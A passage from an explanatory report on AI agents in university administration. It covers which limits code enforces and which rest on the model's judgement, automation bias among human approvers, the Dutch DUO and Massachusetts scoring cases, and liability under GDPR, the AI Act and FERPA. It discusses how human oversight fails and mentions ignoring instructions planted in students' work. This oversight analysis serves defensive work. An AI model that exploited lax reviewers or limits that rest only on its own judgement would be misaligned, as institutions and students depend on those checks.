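| Stop on Friday at five | Software, through an expiry time |
| Change dates but not marks | Software, if no tool or login lets the agent enter marks |
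| Send no more than 30 messages a day | Software, by counting them |
| Extend deadlines only for students who asked | Software if students ask through a form, otherwise the model's reading of their emails |
| Keep a student's illness out of announcements | The model's judgement, unless a person reads each announcement first |
| Ignore instructions inside students' work | The model's judgement |
| Ask when a request is unclear | The model's judgement |

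A school can sometimes move a limit from the lower rows to the upper ones. If students request extensions through a form, software can compare the requests with the changes. The form takes students some effort, and a student in trouble may find it harder to fill in than to write to her teacher. If a limit has to depend on the model's judgement, the school can at least reduce the effects of poor judgement, for example by capping the number of messages.

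Some restrictions instead depend on people following rules. The University of Kansas, for example, tells staff to use university-approved tools for agentic work. Such a rule may influence most staff, but it will not stop an agent in the browser of someone who hasn't read it.

Suppliers do not always say whether code enforces a limit or the model is only instructed to follow it. SchoolAI's browser extension suggests grades for a whole class of assignments in Canvas, and the company promises that the extension never writes a grade or comment to the platform unless the teacher clicks "Apply". That promise holds whatever the model produces if the extension's code has no other way to submit a grade, but a misunderstanding could break it if the company only instructs the model to wait for the click.

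A university can test whether a limit on an agent depends on the model by using a copy of Canvas filled with invented students. A programmer can use the agent's credentials to send Canvas a request to enter a forbidden mark, bypassing the model. If the mark appears in the gradebook, the limit depended on the model. Asking the agent to enter the mark isn't enough, because a refusal shows only that the model declined on that occasion.

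## Do people who approve an agent's actions catch its mistakes?

Where software cannot enforce a limit, a school usually depends on a person to notice the agent's mistakes. All three positions on delegation rely on someone to make the decision, approve the action or audit it afterwards. This human involvement does not help if reviewers accept the agent's mistakes along with its correct work.

### Automation bias and rare mistakes

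Automation bias, or accepting a machine's suggestion unchecked, affects experts as well as beginners. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) distinguishes two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. For example, a registrar might approve an agent's recommendation to drop a student from organic chemistry even though the transcript on her screen shows that the student has the prerequisite. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, as when the registrar overlooks a missing credit that the agent did not flag.

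Suppose a reviewer sees 200 proposed changes to student records, of which four are wrong. If the mistakes fall at random, she will read an average of 39 correct proposals before she meets one, and there is a 31 percent chance that the first 50 contain none. If she approved everything unread, she would be right 98 percent of the time. She may never hear about the other 2 percent, and so come to believe that checking is a waste of time.

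Her approval rate reveals little about how well she checks:

| What the reviewer does | Wrong proposals stopped | Correct proposals stopped | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 of 4 | 0 of 196 | 100 percent |
| Checks every record and makes no mistakes | 4 of 4 | 0 of 196 | 98 percent |
| Rejects whatever looks odd | 2 of 4 | 2 of 196 | 98 percent |
| Rejects four at random | Usually 0 of 4 | Usually 4 of 196 | 98 percent |

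Tracking rejections, as Singapore's guidance advises, would expose a reviewer who approves everything, but it could not distinguish the other three from one another. Telling them apart requires finding out what happened to the four mistakes.

A more accurate agent makes the reviewer's job harder, because she sees mistakes less often. The student may still be better off. Suppose an agent gets four proposals in 200 wrong and the reviewer catches half of them, so two mistakes get through. If a more accurate agent got only one in 200 wrong, only one mistake would get through even if she stopped checking.

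### The LearnLM trial in UK classrooms

The closest thing to a classroom test of approval before action is a randomised trial that Google ran with Eedi, an online mathematics platform, in five UK secondary schools in May and June 2025. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, 2025) reports the results. LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, drafted chat messages to pupils aged 13 to 15 who had answered a question wrongly. One of 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, read each draft and approved, edited or replaced it before the pupil saw it. Of the 165 pupils, 74 received tutoring, and the platform randomly assigned each of their sessions to a tutor working alone or a tutor supervising LearnLM. The other 91 received pre-written hints.

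Tutors sent 74.4 percent of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged. Most of their 926 changes improved the teaching. About 44 percent adjusted the pace, often because LearnLM kept questioning a pupil who already had the answer and wanted to leave. Another 34 percent made a message clearer, and 20 percent changed its tone. After a supervised LearnLM session, pupils answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66.2 percent of the time, compared with 60.7 percent after a session with a tutor alone. The plausible range for the difference was from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better, so there may have been no real advantage.

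The LearnLM team also reports only five factual errors, or 0.1 percent of all drafts. In one, the draft had a pupil claiming that the highest common factor of 6 and 9 was 2, and the tutor corrected the number to 3. The team found these errors by reviewing only the drafts that tutors had changed. Any error that a tutor missed would be among the 2,691 drafts that went out as written, so we don't know what share of the errors the tutors caught.

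The trial also had no sessions with LearnLM unsupervised, so it cannot show how much the tutors' supervision added. It does show that experienced teachers will keep intervening when about a quarter of drafts need some change. A registrar whose agent is wrong one time in 50 gets far less practice at disagreeing with it. The tutors were also following a live conversation about questions with definite answers, and had agreed to send only messages they would accept as their own.

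Those conditions may not last outside a trial. When the team asked tutors which LearnLM feature was most useful, 82.4 percent chose the ability to support several pupils at once. If a school used that feature to assign each tutor more pupils, tutors would have less time to read each draft.

### Teachers who mark with AI suggestions

In a pilot at schools around Puget Sound, Washington, teachers used an AI platform to write rubrics, mark work and give feedback. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) reports that the teachers did not treat the platform's output as final and valued its comments even when they doubted its scores. The teachers had volunteered, and some did not complete the final survey. Teachers who are willing to overrule a score may still miss scores that are wrong.

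*Human or AI?* (2025) gave teachers ten pieces of student work from a design course, each with three unlabelled scores: one from a teaching assistant, one from an AI system and a hybrid. Teachers were asked which score they agreed with most. The teaching assistant's score was the most popular for six pieces, the AI's for four and the hybrid for none. The study measured preference, and there may have been no correct score. When the AI and an instructor both rated how much empathy a piece of work showed, they agreed slightly less often than chance would predict.

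When an agent grades exams against a marking scheme, a lecturer who checks single scripts may miss a small but consistent bias. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) describes an agent that marked handwritten university exams. Its total scores had a correlation of 0.97 with human scores, so the two ranked students in almost the same order. But the agent was too generous by 0.68 marks on average, and it was generous again when the researchers repeated the marking a week later. A lecturer who checked one script would see a mark very close to her own and could reasonably approve it. To notice the generosity, she would have to mark a batch herself and compare averages. By then, the extra marks could have lifted a student who deserved 49.5 over a pass mark of 50. The researchers recommend using the agent to assist instructors, and advise against letting it replace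 them for students near a grade boundary.

None of these three studies gave teachers marks known to be wrong and counted how many they corrected. A university needs that number before it can treat a teacher's approval as a safeguard.

### The Massachusetts essay scores

In 2025 an AI system wrongly scored about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in MCAS, the Massachusetts state school tests. The state education department blamed a temporary technical problem, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). The department said the error affected an average of one or two students in each of 145 districts. That seems inconsistent with its own total, since 1,400 essays across 145 districts is nearly ten per district.

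A teacher in Lowell noticed the problem in mid-July, according to Briefly's summary of the same story. Every year the state sends districts preliminary results and gives them a period to query scores. When a Lowell official re-marked three essays, one score was off by one point, another was off by two, and the third went from zero to six out of seven. The testing contractor, Cognia, then rescored the affected essays and rechecked random batches, and the matter was over by early August. According to the newsletter of ClassCloud, an education technology company, the official read nearly 1,000 essays herself and found that the system was deducting points from pupils who had quoted a passage without quotation marks.

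This was review after action, and it worked because the results were still preliminary and someone who could judge the essays read them. A zero for a competent essay is also easy to spot, whereas a four that should have been a five would probably have gone unquestioned. Only about one essay in 540 was scored wrongly, so someone rereading 100 essays at random would have had a 17 percent chance of finding a mistake. The error reached 145 districts, but according to the published accounts, a single teacher discovered it.

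### When people and AI decide together

Outside education, researchers have often compared people working with AI against each working alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came mainly in decision-making tasks, while content creation showed more promise. According to MIT Sloan, the business school where the work was done, combinations were most likely to succeed where people outperformed the AI.

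When the AI was better than the person at a task, giving the person the final say tended to make results worse. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) gives the example of spotting fake reviews, where AI alone was right 73 percent of the time and adding a human decision-maker lowered that accuracy.

The reviewer with 200 proposals shows how this can happen. Let e and c again be the error rate and the share of errors caught, and let f be the share of correct proposals that she wrongly changes. Her review reduces the number of errors only if

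c × e > f × (1 − e)

If c is 50 percent, the reviewer corrects two of the four wrong proposals. If she also spoils 2 percent of the 196 correct ones, she adds about four errors, and the total rises from four to six. With a poor agent that gets 40 of the 200 wrong, she corrects 20 and spoils about three, so the total falls from 40 to 23. The same reviewer can therefore greatly reduce a weak agent's errors but slightly increase a strong agent's.

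There are two reasons not to apply this result directly to a registrar's office. Wrongly refusing an enrolment usually just delays it, whereas a wrong answer in an experiment is final. The experiments also gave people and AI much the same information, as far as the task allowed, while a registrar may know things that the agent doesn't, such as that an adviser promised a waiver or that August transcripts arrive late. In such cases she outperforms even an agent that reasons better than she does, so her approval is most useful there. However, the models in these experiments were much weaker than those of 2026, so a present-day agent is more likely to outperform her on routine cases.

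### Officials who oversee algorithms

Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty of them restricted fully automated decisions, 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". He argues that the research supports none of these approaches, because people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong.

Green collects evidence of both excessive trust and bad overrides. London police using live facial recognition believed its matches three times as often as the matches were correct. American judges often overrode software that estimated a defendant's risk, but mainly to detain people it had recommended for release. Several studies found that the judges were harsher towards Black defendants than white ones with the same score. As an exception, Green reports that staff who screened child-welfare calls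 in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their system's errors.

Green also argues that oversight rules can do harm by making a flawed system look acceptable. An agency that would hesitate to let an inaccurate algorithm decide alone may adopt it once a rule gives an official the last word. If the official can't catch the algorithm's errors, the public is exposed to them with a false sense of security, and the official may also be blamed. Green recommends improving a system that needs frequent overriding, or no longer using it.

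This is a serious objection to any university that responds to doubts about an agent by adding an "approve" button, but it is weaker where a reviewer can check the answer. Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which nobody can check at the time. Green's claim that judging a prediction is harder than making one may not hold for a registrar who checks a student's transcript to see whether they passed CHEM 102.

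*Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder view from education researchers who met in Germany in June 2025. They considered oversight necessary but insufficient, and warned that pressure to save money pushes institutions towards full automation. They also noted that automating some tasks without oversight could free teachers for work that matters more. The group's views came from discussion, and it did not test any reviewers.

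### The Dutch student grant checks

The Netherlands pays a higher grant to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023, its student finance agency, DUO, chose whom to check for false claims partly by using a simple scoring rule based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' home. For example, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024), an 18-year-old vocational student living around the corner from her parents attracted attention sooner than a 22-year-old university student who had moved across the country.

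Staff, rather than the score, decided which students to investigate. They worked down the list in each region, studied the files and chose whom to visit at home. Formally, this was the human judgement that oversight policies require.

Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) measured the disparity at each step, mainly with data from 2014. The rule labelled students with a non-European migration background high-risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin. Staff then widened the disparity by selecting them for home visits 6.2 times as often. Even among students with the same high-risk label, staff were 5.5 times as likely to pick those with a non-European background.

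Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, and it did not establish how the disparity arose at this step. Work instructions may explain part of it. For example, staff left out student houses, where students without a migration background are especially likely to live, according to PwC's *Onderzoek misbruik uitwonendenbeurs* (2024), an investigation for the education ministry. An official could follow that instruction fairly in every file and still send inspectors mostly to students with a migration background.

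PwC also found that a small number of employees handled the whole process with little quality control. Of the students they investigated, 69 percent had done nothing wrong. That share stayed fairly constant for a decade but did not lead to a change in method. Officials knew as early as 2010 that the process mainly selected vocational students with surnames that did not sound Dutch. The rule scored more than 350,000 students, according to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025).

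DUO selected nearly 25,000 students for visits and penalised about 10,000. The government apologised for indirect discrimination in 2024. In *Vragen van het lid Soepboer* (2024), a set of written answers to parliament, the education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, accepted that human involvement does not necessarily correct an algorithm's bias and had strengthened it in this case. In April 2026 the ministry accepted the state's liability and put the cost of compensation at about €80 million, according to *Brief van de minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026).

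The staff used their discretion freely, so automation bias does not fully explain this case. They judged one file at a time, and the discrimination was visible only across thousands of files. Appeals did not reveal it either. DUO upheld objections equally often whatever the student's origin, but between 79 and 85 percent of those who objected had a non-European background, because they were the people DUO had investigated. If a university used an agent to flag essays for suspected cheating and lecturers decided which flags to pursue, it could likewise select students unfairly even if each hearing was fair.

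### What makes review better

Asking the reviewer to decide before she sees the agent's suggestion has the best support. Green cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm's advice after making a preliminary decision themselves. He calls the method promising but wants more research. The experiments did not involve registrars or teachers, so the evidence is moderate at best. The method uses up much of the time the agent saves, so it suits a financial aid award better than a deadline extension.

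Sending people fewer and harder cases should help, but the evidence is indirect. If software could safely clear 150 of the 200 proposals and leave the four mistakes among the other 50, the share of wrong proposals the reviewer sees would rise from 2 to 8 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that human-AI combinations do well where people outperform AI also supports this approach. But, as with any escalation, the reviewer will never see a mistake that the agent has classed as routine.

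An office can also plant errors, for example by adding 20 proposals it knows to be wrong to the usual 200. About one in nine proposals would then be wrong instead of one in 50, which might keep the reviewer alert, although none of the studies described here tested this. The stronger reason to plant errors is to measure the reviewer's catch rate. If she stops 12 of the 20, her estimated catch rate is 60 percent, though with so few planted errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 percent. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and the software must keep any she approves out of students' records.

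None of these studies varied the time reviewers had per case and counted the mistakes they caught, so the argument for giving reviewers enough time rests on arithmetic. If checking a transcript against the catalogue takes three minutes, checking 200 proposals takes ten hours. If the office allows one hour, the reviewer can check only about 20 of them.

Reviewers need the authority to refuse, but it does little by itself. Green points out that officials in most high-stakes settings already had that authority, and DUO's staff had plenty of it. The studies offer less evidence on whether reviewers do better when refusing carries no penalty. Some agencies require a written reason and a supervisor's approval for every override, which Green lists among the measures that still need testing. This requirement may discourage careless overrides, but it also makes agreeing with the machine easier than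 overriding it. An office that wants honest refusals could also ask for a short reason for a sample of approvals.

Training and explanations are popular ways to help people catch mistakes, but both have a poor record. Training reduces automation bias without eliminating it, and the bias persists even when people are explicitly told to verify. Explanations can make matters worse. In several experiments, they increased people's trust in wrong recommendations. This is another reason to have an agent link to the line in the transcript instead of writing a paragraph about it.

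### Approval before action and review afterwards

Requiring approval before an agent acts reliably gives a person the chance to stop something she could not undo later. She is most likely to catch a mistake that is visible in the proposal, such as the wrong student's name, or one that conflicts with information she has and the agent lacks. The evidence gives no reason to expect her to catch most of the rare errors in a long run of plausible proposals. Approving cases one at a time is also a poor way to find a small bias that affects everyone or a large one that affects a particular group.

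Review after action is better suited to finding those patterns, because an auditor can compare thousands of results. Statistics on students' origins revealed a pattern that DUO's officials could not see in single files. The timing of the review also matters. Massachusetts corrected its scores within weeks because it had set aside a period for complaints before the results became final. The Dutch checks ran for more than ten years, and the agency commissioned a proper analysis only after journalists had reported the problem. None of these studies compared approval and later review on the same work, so they don't show which catches more mistakes overall.

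A college can use both approval and auditing without doubling its work by requiring approval for the few actions that are serious and hard to reverse, and auditing a sample of all actions, including approved ones. Automation bias can affect the audit too. An auditor who starts from the agent's entry may accept it as readily as the first reviewer did, so she should work out the transfer credit from the original documents before looking at what the agent recorded.

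## Who answers when an agent gets it wrong?

Neither approval nor auditing stops every mistake, so some will reach students. Suppose Leila transfers from a community college to a university in January with a scholarship of $6,000 a year. To keep it, she must complete 24 credits over the academic year, counting those from her old college. That college divides the year into quarters, and her 18 quarter credits are worth 12 at the university. An admissions officer converts them correctly and enters 12 on her transfer record. Leila completes another 12 in the spring, for a total of 24.

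In June an agent checks every scholarship. It reads the 12 transfer credits, finds that they came from a college with quarters, and converts them again:

12 × 2/3 = 8

The agent adds the 12 credits from the spring, gets 20, and proposes cancelling Leila's scholarship. A clerk in the aid office sees "20 credits completed, 24 required" above an "approve" button. His screen has no link to the transfer record, and he has 200 proposals to get through that afternoon, so he clicks the button. Leila finds out in August, when the university sends her a bill that is $6,000 higher than she expected and due in three weeks.

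The university bought the agent from the company that sells its student information system, and that company pays a developer for the use of a language model. Everyone involved can point to someone else. The clerk relied on the agent, the university had a clerk check it, the seller told customers in its contract to review the output, and the developer never knew its model was reading transfer records. The EDU Ledger's *Who, Me?* (2026), an opinion article, argues that AI lets institutions pass blame along a workflow like this even when people remain in the loop.

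### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. People are normally responsible for a machine only if they can know how it will behave and have some control over it. A company that builds a faulty lift meets those conditions, and so does an operator who ignores the manual. But a learning machine follows rules that nobody wrote and that may change with use. Matthias thought that if neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do, it is unfair to blame either. He called this a responsibility gap, and said society could either give up such machines or accept that its usual ways of assigning responsibility don't cover them.

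Responsibility doesn't usually require predicting exactly what will go wrong and for whom. Nobody at the developer wrote a rule for converting credits twice, and nobody could have predicted that it would happen to Leila, but the university knew that transcripts use different credit systems and that agents sometimes misread them. It could have run the agent on 50 old records from colleges that use quarters and compared the results with the staff's decisions. Matthias's argument is more persuasive for errors that no reasonable test would have revealed.

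In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a different problem, in which people blame the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In what Elish called a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator protects an automated system and its makers by absorbing the blame when the system fails, despite having had little control over it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for which early accounts blamed the operators. A light on their panel had led them to think a valve was closed, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it.

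The clerk is in a similar position. His screen showed the agent's total but not the record behind it, and his name is on the approval. Elish's argument would not excuse every clerk, though. If a clerk had ten minutes for each case and could open the transfer record with one click, but approved the proposal without looking at the record, he would deserve a share of the blame.

One reply to Matthias is that institutions can assign responsibility before anything goes wrong. Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, argued in 2015 that responsibility gaps are not inevitable, because people choose which duties go with building and using a machine. A university can make its director of financial aid answerable for every award the agent handles, even if she could not have foreseen an error.

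This settles who must put things right, but not who deserves blame, so part of Matthias's puzzle remains. Leila mainly needs her scholarship back. A bigger worry is that the director will become another crumple zone unless she can also reduce the clerks' workload, spend money on testing and switch the agent off.

### What each party owes

| Party | What it controlled | What it owes |
|---|---|---|
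| Clerk | One approval, and whether to object to the workload | An honest check within the time he has, and a refusal when he can't check |
| University | The scholarship rules, the choice and testing of the agent, the number of cases per clerk | The scholarship, any late fees, and a search for other students with the same error |
| Platform seller | The approval screen, the logs, and tests across all its customers | A product that works as described, access to the logs, a repair, and a warning to other customers |
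| Model developer | The model's training, its published limits and the timing of changes | Accurate information about what the model does badly, and notice before it changes |

The university owes Leila the most, whoever was at fault, because she met the terms of the scholarship and only the university can restore it. It can try to recover the cost from the seller afterwards. The seller would be more to blame if the agent had converted credits twice at 40 other universities and nobody had warned this one. The developer's share of the blame is probably small unless, for example, it replaced the model in May without telling anyone.

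Leila has little reason to pursue the clerk, because employers in the United States and the United Kingdom are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work. She may not get far against the seller either, because she has no contract with it. A new EU product liability directive covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026, but it compensates people only for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a lost scholarship alone.

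### Blaming the software in court

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024, the airline suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives after his grandmother died. It told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

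The tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It also saw no reason why a customer should know that one page was accurate and another was not. Moffatt won about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerns a false statement rather than an action. But a university whose chatbot told Leila in March that she had enough credits would have trouble arguing that she should have checked the handbook.

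California has since ruled out a related defence by statute. AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in a civil case that it caused the harm autonomously. In Leila's case, this rule could apply to the developer, the seller and the university. They could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else, such as the clerk, was partly at fault.

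### Whether a click makes it a human decision

Some of Leila's rights depend on whether the clerk's approval counts as human involvement in the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects. Organisations may make such decisions only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If they rely on a contract or consent, they must at least let Leila give her view, contest the result and have a human intervene. If they rely on a law, that law must set out suitable safeguards.

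If a human approves everything the software proposes, the organisation might claim that Article 22 does not apply. The main case on this is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment after a German credit agency. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weightings secret and said its customers made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused almost every applicant whose score was too low.

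The Court of Justice ruled on 7 December 2023 that producing a score is itself an automated decision when someone else "draws strongly" on it to decide about a contract. Otherwise, SCHUFA would not have had to give the loan applicant an explanation, because the lender made the decision, and the lender could not have explained how SCHUFA calculated her score.

This reasoning fits Leila's case fairly well, because the agent's total determined the result and the clerk had no other information to use. The fit is imperfect because the university ran the agent itself and could find out how it reached 20. A court might not need the SCHUFA argument, because EU data protection regulators advised in 2018 that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 with token human involvement. They said the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

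Article 22 may become weaker. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing it as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the provision would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states agreed their position on the package on 21 October 2026, but the European Parliament had not yet adopted one, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. Until the two agree on a final text, the current Article 22 applies.

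The United Kingdom has already relaxed its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026, lets organisations make most such decisions without one of the three justifications. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them comment, contest the decision and have a human intervene. The Act treats a decision as automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in making it.

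In both systems, a university has a reason to insist that the clerk's click was a real decision, because Leila loses these safeguards if it was. But the university would then be admitting that its own employee cancelled a scholarship without opening the student's record, which is unlikely to help it in an appeal.

### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems by use. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the Act's list of high-risk uses in education: deciding admission or assigning students to institutions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* gives the example of software that decides who is eligible for a scholarship from income, expenses and family size, which the Commission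 includes because the money determines access to an institution. Leila's case is less certain because she is already enrolled and her scholarship depends on credits, even though losing the money could end her studies.

The Act exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a preparatory task. The Commission's examples include software that extracts and organises data from application files. An agent that proposes cancelling a scholarship does more than that. A tool that only listed each student's credits would probably be exempt. But if it listed 8 transfer credits for Leila instead of 12, a clerk who applied the rule perfectly would still cancel her scholarship, because of an error made entirely in the preparatory step.

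A system can never use the exemption if it profiles people, which means automatically evaluating personal characteristics such as their economic situation or behaviour. The seller initially judges whether its product is exempt, and must document its reasons before putting the product on the market. A university that uses a general-purpose agent for a high-risk purpose may take on the seller's duties.

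For high-risk systems, the Act divides human oversight between the seller and the institution. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the seller to design the system so that reviewers can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. *Article 26* requires the institution to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The institution must also monitor the system, tell people that it is using AI in decisions about them, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Leila's clerk had the authority to refuse but probably lacked the required support, given a queue of 200 cases and a screen that didn't show the record.

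In December 2026 none of these duties yet applied to her university. An amending law, published on 24 July 2026, had moved the start date for high-risk uses in education from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The Commission's guidelines on which systems are high-risk were still a draft, due to be finalised by August 2027, so the examples in them may change. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems already on the market on 2 December 2027 must comply only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A public university that counts as an authority could therefore run the agent that failed Leila for more than three years before these rules applied to it.

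Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document their models for the companies that build on them. This documentation might help the seller discover that a model is poor at converting credits, but the requirement doesn't entitle Leila to anything.

### Getting an explanation and a correction

Leila needs to know that the agent counted 8 credits. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises a judgment of 27 February 2025 on what an explanation under the GDPR must contain. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to learn which of her data the system had used and how, in terms that let her understand and challenge the decision. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, but telling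 her how far different data would have changed the result could help. If the company claimed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to show the material to a court or regulator, which would decide how much she could see.

A good explanation for Leila would be one sentence that lets her see the mistake immediately: "We counted 8 transfer credits, and with 12 you would have kept the scholarship."

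According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the AI Act also gives a person whom a decision significantly harms the right to ask the institution for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers decisions that people make based on a high-risk system's output, so she could ask for an explanation whether or not the clerk's click was meaningful.

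It is unclear whether she could use this right yet. The postponement covers the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which has applied since 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are among those postponed. A university could reasonably argue that no system qualifies before December 2027.

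In the United States, FERPA requires a university to let Leila inspect her records within 45 days of a request, including records that someone else keeps on the university's behalf, according to STL.News' *DOJ Parental Rights Opinion Targets School Records* (2026). The Department of Education told schools in August 2026 that FERPA does not distinguish between official and unofficial records, as FAIR's *A Win for Transparency in Schools* (2026) reports. An agent's log of how it calculated her credits might therefore count as her record even if only the seller stores it. But the university may take the full 45 days, and her bill is due in three weeks.

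She can also ask the university to correct an inaccurate entry and, if it refuses, get a hearing. That should correct the 8 credits, but FERPA doesn't require the university to reconsider the scholarship. The Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that students can't sue under FERPA.

FERPA also applies earlier, when a university connects an agent to its records. The university may share records with a contractor without students' consent if the contractor does work that staff would otherwise do, has a legitimate educational interest in the records, uses them under the university's direct control and does not pass them on improperly. The university can meet these conditions through a contract with the agent's seller, but it probably doesn't meet them when a clerk pastes transcripts into a chatbot on his personal account.

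A constitutional argument may get her further at a public university. In dismissing teachers, Houston's school district relied on scores that a private company, SAS, calculated from pupils' test results. SAS kept its software secret, so teachers could not check their scores. The district also could not easily correct a single score, because that meant rerunning the analysis for everyone and perhaps changing other teachers' scores. In 2017 a federal court in Texas allowed the teachers' claim to go to trial, reasoning that they had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct and so might lose their jobs without due process. The case settled that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify.

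That ruling does not bind other courts, and constitutional due process does not apply to private universities. Leila would also have to show that she had a protected interest in the scholarship. This should be easier for someone who already holds a scholarship under written renewal terms than for an applicant. If she showed this, the university could not answer her by saying the seller's method was secret.

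### A named owner and an audit trail

Leila should be able to learn what happened in June without going to court. The university can prepare by naming one person who answers for the agent. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that organisations often point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. It recommends that they record who reviews the output, what that person may decide, what should make them intervene and where they send difficult cases. At Leila's university, the clerk would review the agent's output, but the director of financial aid would answer for the result.

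The director then needs an audit trail, a record of what the agent read, decided and did, and with whose permission. In Leila's case, it would contain the following.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case and time | Leila's scholarship renewal, 12 June, 2:32 pm |
| Principal and owner | Financial aid office, with its director as owner |
| Permission | May propose a cancellation, but may not carry one out |
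| Agent and model | Name and exact version of each |
| Records read | Transfer record (12 credits, already converted) and spring transcript (12 credits) |
| Rule | 24 credits in the academic year, with the date of the policy |
| Calculation | 12 × 2/3 = 8, then 8 + 12 = 20 |
| Proposal | Cancel $6,000 for next year |
| What the reviewer saw | The total and the requirement, without the transfer record |
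| Review | Clerk's name, approved after 9 seconds, case 87 of 200 |
| Effect | Scholarship removed and bill changed at 2:33 pm |
| Notice | None sent |
| Appeal and reversal | Deadline, name of the person who can restore the award, and later the outcome |

The calculation reveals the mistake, and the two rows about the review help the director assign blame fairly. A log with only the clerk's name and the word "approved" could easily create a moral crumple zone. The fuller log lets the director see that the clerk had no way to check the total, and that she or the seller should have given him one. The agent needs its own identity in the system so that the log does not record its actions as the clerk's.

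The calculation must come from the tool calls and the values they returned, because the model's later explanation may be wrong. The log also needs protection, since it holds a student's grades and finances in one place. Six months is a short time to keep it. If Leila's parents paid the August bill and she discovered the error in January, a log from June might already be gone. The university should keep the log at least until both the appeal period and the affected academic year have ended.

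### Notice, reasons and appeal

Nobody wrote to Leila in June. If the university had told her that it planned to cancel the scholarship in three weeks because it had counted 8 transfer credits and 12 from the spring, she could have replied with her transcript before losing anything. Notice before the cancellation would have helped her far more than an explanation afterwards. The notice should go to an address she checks in the summer, and a reminder should follow if she doesn't reply, because she may only be away.

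An appeal should go to someone who can restore the money that day. If Leila reaches a help desk that can only forward her message to the clerk, or a chatbot that reruns the same agent, she may get 20 again. Whoever hears her appeal should start from the original transcripts. Meanwhile, the university should suspend the extra $6,000 on her bill and keep her place in her courses. Otherwise she might have to leave in September because she can't pay, then win her appeal in October.

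A successful appeal should also trigger a search for other cases of the same error. Other students from colleges on the quarter system may have lost scholarships in June, and some will have assumed that the university was right. The director can use the audit trail to find every case where the agent multiplied credits by two-thirds. Those students should get their money back without appealing.

### Contract terms with the seller

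The university can do much of this only if the seller cooperates, so it should settle the terms before buying. For a case like Leila's, it would want the contract to provide:

- the complete log of any student's case within five working days
- notice before the seller changes the model, with enough time to test it again
- a prompt warning when another customer finds an error that could affect its own students
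- compensation for losses that the product causes, including the cost of rechecking old cases
- no clause that makes the university solely liable whenever a member of staff clicks "approve"

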